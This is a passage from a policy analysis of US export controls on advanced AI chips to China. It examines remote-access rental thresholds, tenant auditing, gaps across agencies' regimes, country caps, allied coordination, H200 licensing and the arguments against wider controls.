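operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips

Suppose a Chinese company rents 300 B200s, just under the remote access threshold. At 16-bit precision, their combined peak is 300 × 2,250 trillion = 6.75 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Running at 40% of that peak for 30 days, they would perform about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a fifth of the estimated total for training DeepSeek's V3. At that rate, the company could match V3's training run in under five months without exceeding the threshold. Auditors could detect this by measuring the tenant's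 total computing, but not by counting chips.

If the company cannot measure how heavily the chips were used, it has to assume a figure, and assuming 80% instead of 40% doubles the estimate. A customer can also rent from several companies, none of which sees the total. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about suspicious customers, as American banks do to detect fraud.

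It is harder to find out what the tenant is computing. Training a large model usually keeps many chips busy together for weeks, while a public chatbot's load rises and falls with its users. An operator can often tell the two apart by looking at power use and network traffic, without reading any data. These patterns are much less useful for checking whether a tenant qualifies for the remote access rule's exemption for recommender systems, because companies train those on large clusters too. The operator would have to see the tenant's code or data, or rely on the tenant's description.

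Special hardware might eventually allow a chip to confirm what kind of program it is running without revealing the program. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed this as an unsolved research question, along with how to prevent such tools from being used for excessive surveillance. Even good measurements would miss some dangerous uses. Avellar and Grunewald note that designing certain weapons may not need exceptional computing power, so a military customer could look like an ordinary small tenant.

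Some methods intrude on privacy much more than others. A timing check reveals only a rough location, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that would calculate its own position and report only that it was in a permitted area. Computing records are much more sensitive, because a competitor could learn from them when a company was training its next model and roughly how large it would be. Customers may not trust Nvidia or an American agency with that information, and a European operator might break local law by handing it over. Auditing only tenants above a set size would protect most customers, but the large tenants still audited have the most valuable secrets.

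### BIS's staff and budget

The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, more than twice the agency's 2024 budget of about $191 million. In 2024, BIS had fewer than 600 staff to write rules, review licences and investigate violations. In 2023, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that $510 million of servers reached China within a few weeks, which is more than the agency's entire 2027 budget request.

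*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a spring 2026 article in Transformer, described BIS's resources as "extremely constrained". Avellar and Grunewald add that BIS's technology is outdated and that even $450 million would not fully close the gap. They therefore prefer methods companies can carry out themselves, with BIS reviewing the results. This would save officials' time, but companies would be checking customers whose business they want to keep. Private auditors would have a similar conflict of interest if the companies they inspected also chose and paid them. BIS could reduce that conflict by assigning the auditors itself and repeating a random sample of their inspections, which would still require more officers abroad.

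## Making the regimes cover each other

A developer that wants restricted computing power needs only one route that the controls miss. The table shows how the six main instruments applied to seven routes as of December 2026. "Covered" means the instrument applies to the whole route, although officials may still grant a licence. "Partly" means it applies in some cases, and "open" means it does not apply.

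| Route | Chip licences | Entity List | Remote access rule | Foundry rule | Outbound investment rules | AI companies' terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips for use in China | Covered | Partly | Partly | Open | Open | Open |
| Renting chips abroad | Partly | Partly | Partly | Open | Open | Open |
| Buying through subsidiaries | Partly | Partly | Partly | Open | Open | Open |
| Resale and smuggling | Partly | Partly | Open | Open | Open | Open |
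| Model weights and hosted models | Open | Partly | Open | Open | Open | Partly |
| Investment | Open | Open | Open | Open | Partly | Open |
| Ordering chips from foundries | Partly | Partly | Open | Partly | Open | Open |

Direct purchase is the only route that a control covers completely, and BIS now grants some licences for it. Renting is subject to three partial controls, but a Chinese company can avoid all of them by renting 600 H100s from an unlisted Japanese operator. Chips for Japan need no destination licence, the Entity List does not apply, and 600 H100s come to about 9.5 million TPP, which is under the remote access threshold.

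These marks describe new transactions, and chips already in place are harder to control. Reuters reported that the May 2026 guidance on the headquarters test did not require suppliers to stop servicing those chips.

Closing some of the gaps would require new powers from Congress. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate rentals inside the United States. The American Action Forum describes a companion bill, the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports Act, which would let BIS control exports of certain AI systems, possibly including model weights.

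Other gaps exist because the instruments use different definitions, count chips separately and keep separate records. BIS and the Treasury disagree about which companies are Chinese, and the remote access threshold does not count chips the tenant already owns. Exporters, cloud companies and investors also keep their own records. Officials could give the instruments the same definitions, totals and records. The alternative, widening each instrument until it covers a whole route alone, would subject companies to several overlapping regimes.

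### One definition of a Chinese company

BIS's headquarters test, the Treasury's count of Chinese shareholdings and Anthropic's ownership limit each cover different companies. Under a common definition, a company covered by any of the three would count as Chinese for chip sales, rentals, investment and access to hosted models.

That would close the gap for companies run from Singapore but mostly owned by Chinese citizens, which only the Treasury now treats as Chinese. BIS made a similar case for consistency in November, when it described the remote access rule as "further aligning" the protections for rented computing with those for shipped hardware. But the Treasury did not bring its wider definition into that rule.

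The Treasury may have held back because its definition is hard to apply to chip sales. Investors usually see a company's share register before they buy, but a server dealer would have to find out the citizenship of every customer's shareholders. Mistakes could also do more harm in chip sales. A start-up that American investors must avoid can raise money elsewhere, but an AI company that cannot buy or rent advanced chips may have no business left. A Chinese-born founder living in Singapore could lose access to chips because of their citizenship.

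A single definition would also give companies only one test to get around. The founders of a Chinese start-up could sell 51% to friendly foreigners, keep control through private contracts and pass every agency's test. Today such a company might satisfy BIS but fail the Treasury's test. The agencies could keep some of that protection by sharing ownership data and applying their own cut-offs. Exporters and investors would then consult the same ownership record, but the Treasury could ban a deal at a level of Chinese ownership that BIS would accept.

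### Adding purchases and rentals together

The remote access threshold applies to one data centre or a linked group, so a Chinese company can rent 10 million TPP from each of three unconnected operators without needing a licence. Chips the company owns do not count towards the threshold. A company that received a licence for 10,000 H200s in Shanghai would have about 158 million TPP there, 13 times the rental threshold, and could still rent up to the threshold abroad.

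BIS could instead keep one account for each ultimate parent company and add up everything its subsidiaries buy and rent. In the example of the three operators, the second contract would take the company past the limit. The history of the controls gives this idea some support. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults the 2022 rule for underestimating how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips. That rule also relied heavily on the speed of the connections between chips, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after sale. A limit on the total across all chips is harder to evade by redesigning one of them.

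The AI Diffusion Rule already linked purchases to rentals in a limited way. According to Hogan Lovells, some buyers in favoured countries had to certify that they would not transfer the chips elsewhere, including by renting them to customers elsewhere. BIS had to receive the certificate before the first export if the chips in a shipment totalled more than 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

A running total would be expensive to maintain. Operators would have to report small Chinese tenants too, because three small contracts can add up to a large one. A reporting floor of 1,000,000 TPP, or about 63 H100s, would exempt most ordinary customers, and a company would then have to rent from at least 13 operators to exceed the threshold without being reported. Japanese or European operators might break their own confidentiality laws by reporting tenants to Washington. The total would also miss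 smuggled chips, and a company that had used up its allowance would have more reason to buy them.

### Country caps or end-use licences

The remote access rule depends on what the exporter or operator knows about the tenants. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips reached a country, regardless of who used them. Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the rule's combination of limits on destination, volume and end user, which was meant to let the government see where the chips were.

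Countries in neither the favoured group nor the D:5 group would each have had an allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Because the limit was in TPP, each more powerful generation of chips would have reduced the number allowed, to about 5,600 for Nvidia's Rubin. An operator could have avoided the country's allowance by becoming a "validated end user", which meant accepting security requirements. Some of these would not have applied until January 2026, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

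The cap would have changed some of the largest cases since then. The cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia had roughly 36,000 Blackwell chips, or about 1.3 billion TPP at the B200's speed. Unless the operator had won special status, that project alone would have exceeded Malaysia's whole three-year allowance, and BIS would not have had to prove who the tenant was to enforce the cap.

But a cap does not control who uses the chips it allows. A Chinese company could have rented most of a small country's allowance, subject to the other rules. Small orders were another weakness, because a buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, and those chips did not count towards the country's total. A smuggler with ten front companies could have ordered 17,000 H100s a year. By comparison, the remote access threshold allows 757 H100s.

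Caps also restrict everyone in a country, including its hospitals and universities. The favoured group included only ten of the EU's 27 members, so Poland, a NATO ally, would have faced the same kind of limit as countries with much weaker ties to the United States. Morrison Foerster writes that the Trump administration abandoned the rule amid protests from industry and American partners and allies. An end-use licence puts most of the burden on operators with large Chinese customers, which seems fairer, but it works only if those operators ask who their customers are and report the answers honestly.

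A national ceiling and an end-use licence work better together than either does alone. BIS could set a high ceiling to flag unusual orders without refusing them, and decide individual cases through the end-use licence. It has partly done this by requiring destination licences for five countries, which let it see the volume going to each country but set no limit.

### Shared records and a lead agency

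An American fund might tell the Treasury about its stake in a Shanghai AI developer in the same month that a Japanese operator names that developer as a tenant in a licence application to BIS. If the agencies matched their records, they would see both who finances the developer and where it gets its computing power. A shared record could also hold chip serial numbers, inspection results and reports from foreign customs services.

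Foreign governments want some of this information too. Malaysia has asked Washington for the names of chip importers, and Singapore's police wanted sales records from Supermicro. But a single database would be an attractive target for Chinese intelligence, because it would show which companies had chips, where they kept them and who rented them. An error in one ownership entry would also spread to every agency that relied on it. Agencies could instead answer each other's specific questions, such as whether a named company appears in their files, which would give investigators much of the benefit with less exposure.

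The more ambitious idea is to put one agency in charge. In 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates called for a single control list, a single licensing agency, one body to coordinate enforcement and one computer system. Congress never created the licensing agency. A lead agency would have avoided some later confusion, such as exporters having to ask whether a rule still had legal force after BIS stopped enforcing it.

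The November 2026 rule was a partial test of central direction, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and BIS must apply it. Having different bodies write and apply a rule can speed up drafting when agencies disagree. In August, a small group within the administration was working on the rule, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*. The drawback is that exporters must then put their questions to an agency that did not write the text. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), published by CSIS, finds that BIS is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. That makes unclear rules a bigger problem for exporters.

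Rivalry between agencies can also be useful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump acknowledged the tension and guessed that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed long before. Still, if the Commerce Department had been the only agency responsible, perhaps nobody in the cabinet would have complained.

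### Rules made with allies

The United States now controls foreign-made products mainly through its foreign direct product rules, which can take effect quickly and don't need any foreign government's consent. But the rules give foreign manufacturers a reason to replace American tools and parts, and foreign officials, such as Singapore's, can refuse to enforce them.

If allies wrote the same rules into their own law, a customs officer in Rotterdam or Osaka could stop a shipment without waiting for a request from Washington. Joint rules would also cover equipment with no American content, and investors who would otherwise replace American ones. A smaller group would have to act outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries agree lists of military and dual-use goods, because the arrangement works by consensus and Russia is a member.

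The United States has tried rewarding allies for aligning their export controls with its own, and is considering pressuring them to do so. In December 2024, BIS exempted Japanese and Dutch chipmaking equipment from some of its rules. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the exemption as a reward for alignment. ABC News reported that a Senate bill would compel allies to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

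Each method has a different weakness. An exemption lets Dutch officials license machines that American suppliers may not sell, and the United States loses some leverage once it grants one. Compulsion may produce a matching law that the other government has little enthusiasm for enforcing. Joint negotiation takes longest, and governments tend to agree only to what the most reluctant of them will accept. Chinese fabs bought heavily during similar delays in the past. The United States could shorten the delay by applying its own rule at once and lifting it for each country whose law matches, with a right to restore it if the two rules later diverge.

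### Licensing H200s while restricting rentals

Any attempt to coordinate the controls has to account for the January 2026 H200 policy, which made sales to China easier while BIS was still working out how to restrict rentals.

Besides the conditions on American supply, volume and remote users, BIS requires an applicant to certify that making chips for China will not take foundry capacity from advanced chips for American users. The recipient must keep the chips physically secure and control how it rents them out. Pillsbury notes that the testing laboratory may check a sample instead of every chip, and that no company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau may control the laboratory. BIS also changed its supercomputer rule so that applications meeting the new conditions get the same case-by-case review under that rule.

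The volume limit grows with American sales. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to users in the United States, it could seek licences for up to 500,000 for China and Macau. Those chips would provide more computing power than ChinaTalk's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China up to the end of 2025. Only about 40,000 H200s have arrived, partly because China has restricted purchases, so Chinese policy may currently limit these sales more than American policy does.

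The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the sales create ambiguity and enforcement problems and give China high-end chips that it would otherwise lack. One enforcement problem is that an investigator who found an H200 in Shanghai before January could assume that somebody had broken the law, but now has to check whether it was sold under a licence.

BIS defended the change as a way to preserve the benefits of American leadership in AI. Supporters of the sales can also argue that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips remain dependent on an American supplier. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, took a harder line when the remote access rule came out. His committee said the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The two positions can be consistent if the H200 no longer counts as one of the most advanced chips, but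 then the restriction on renting H200s abroad is hard to justify.

A consistent policy would be most lenient toward transactions the United States can reverse, so rentals of older chips in allied countries would face the lightest conditions and shipments to China the heaviest. The presumption of denial for H200 sales to Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore reverses this order.

### Controls in the trade talks

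Washington has also traded some controls away for limited periods. Ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China announced much wider export controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and many electronic parts. The truce of November 2025 suspended both. Xinhua links Beijing's latest two-month reprieve for 16 American entities to what the two sides agreed in the eighth round of talks.

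Suspending a rule weakens any joint system, because companies cannot plan around a control that may return in January, and a subsidiary can stock up while it is suspended. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in the 2025 talks, so the department that helped write the remote access rule has also negotiated over what to give up.

BIS released the remote access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of interfering in trade between China and other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted. It also asked for consultation and cited a consensus between the two heads of state, according to Global Times' *China strongly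 opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The warning came days before the summit, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026).

Beijing's most effective threat is probably to restore controls on materials that American and allied manufacturers cannot quickly replace. Those controls would also hurt Japanese and European companies, and their governments might then press Washington to back down on the American rule. American negotiators could decide in advance which controls they will not trade away. A limit on who may own 51% of a parts distributor may be a reasonable concession, but the headquarters test would be a poor one, because the remote access rule and the licences for subsidiaries both depend on it.

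### The case against wider controls

Critics argue that each new restriction creates customers for Huawei. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called the controls a failure in 2025 and said they had given Chinese rivals the motive and government support to develop faster. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia still writes its software for Nvidia's systems. If it moves to Huawei, its engineers will find and fix faults in Huawei's software, making that software easier for the next customer to use. On this view, renting was the least harmful way to serve Chinese demand, because American suppliers kept the revenue and the operator could end the service.

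The record partly supports the critics. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how American officials repeatedly underestimated China's ability to work around technical limits. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, although the controls were meant to keep Chinese production at much older technology. The engineers had strong incentives to achieve this, and stricter controls would strengthen those incentives.

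The best reply is that Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, and would still have buyers if the United States removed every control. Its output is limited by shortages of memory and computing dies. More orders cannot quickly fix those shortages, but the money from them can pay for factories that open years later. The Huawei argument is therefore weak for the next two or three years and stronger for the 2030s. This is also a reason to control chipmaking equipment tightly, since new demand for Huawei's chips matters less if its suppliers cannot expand.

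The same reasoning applies to other countries. A Malaysian operator that waits months for an American licence might turn to Huawei, but Huawei has few chips to spare while Chinese customers are short of them. If Huawei's output grows, the countries that had the most trouble buying from Nvidia will probably be among its first foreign customers.

Critics also say that wider controls burden allies for the sake of an American policy. The exemption for American-owned operators in the five countries makes the rule look partly like help for American cloud companies, and governments that see it that way have less reason to share customs records. Supporters can point to the smuggling cases in Singapore and Malaysia. Those cases justify extra checks there, but they don't justify the exemption, because prosecutors have brought such cases in the United States too. BIS could extend the exemption to allied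 companies that accept the same reporting duties.

The cost in sales is easier to measure. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in one quarter of 2025, mostly for H20 chips it could no longer sell after the government required a licence. SemiAnalysis estimates that $12.58 billion in cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since November. Lost revenue could reduce research spending, and foreign customers may hesitate to depend on a supplier whose government changes the rules without notice.

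This is a real loss only to the extent that the chips don't find other buyers. When chips and memory are scarce, as memory suppliers expected them to be in 2026, Nvidia can sell American companies the chips it would have sold to Chinese ones. The recent fall in B300 rental prices suggests that these buyers may want a discount. If supply caught up with demand, each excluded customer would cost American companies more. The government could then justify wider controls only by showing that they kept a lot of computing power from China, which is another reason to measure the gaps.

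### When overlap is useful

A second control on the same route is a useful backup if it can fail for different reasons from the first. Suppose an exporter's ownership check misses 30% of front companies and a later inspection of the data centre also misses 30%. If the mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of front companies pass both. But if the inspector just compares the building with the exporter's paperwork, false papers that deceived the exporter may also deceive the inspector, and the share that passes both could stay close to 30%.

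Overlapping controls would have helped in the foundry case. Huawei was on the Entity List, but TSMC relied on its customer to say who it was. A transistor count, or a decision by BIS on whether to approve the designer, depends on different evidence. Chip location checks and tenants' billing records would complement each other in the same way, because the checks show where a chip is and the records show who uses it.

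Much of the present overlap is duplication. An exporter, a neocloud and a bank may all check the same tenant by buying a report from the same data company. If that company has missed a hidden shareholder, so will all three, and the tenant will have done the paperwork three times. As worded, the remote access rule also covers large data centres inside China, so an H200 shipment to a Shanghai cloud company may need a licence for two reasons. BIS gains little from this because the same officials would consider the same facts. One agency could check ownership once and issue a certificate that the others accepted, and the money saved could be spent on inspections.

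Overlap can also protect against political changes, because negotiators may suspend a rule at short notice. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the headquarters test still requires a licence to sell advanced chips to a listed Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. This protection works only if each requirement has its own legal basis. BIS could have prevented the year of doubt over the headquarters test by leaving the older requirement in place alongside the AI Diffusion Rule.
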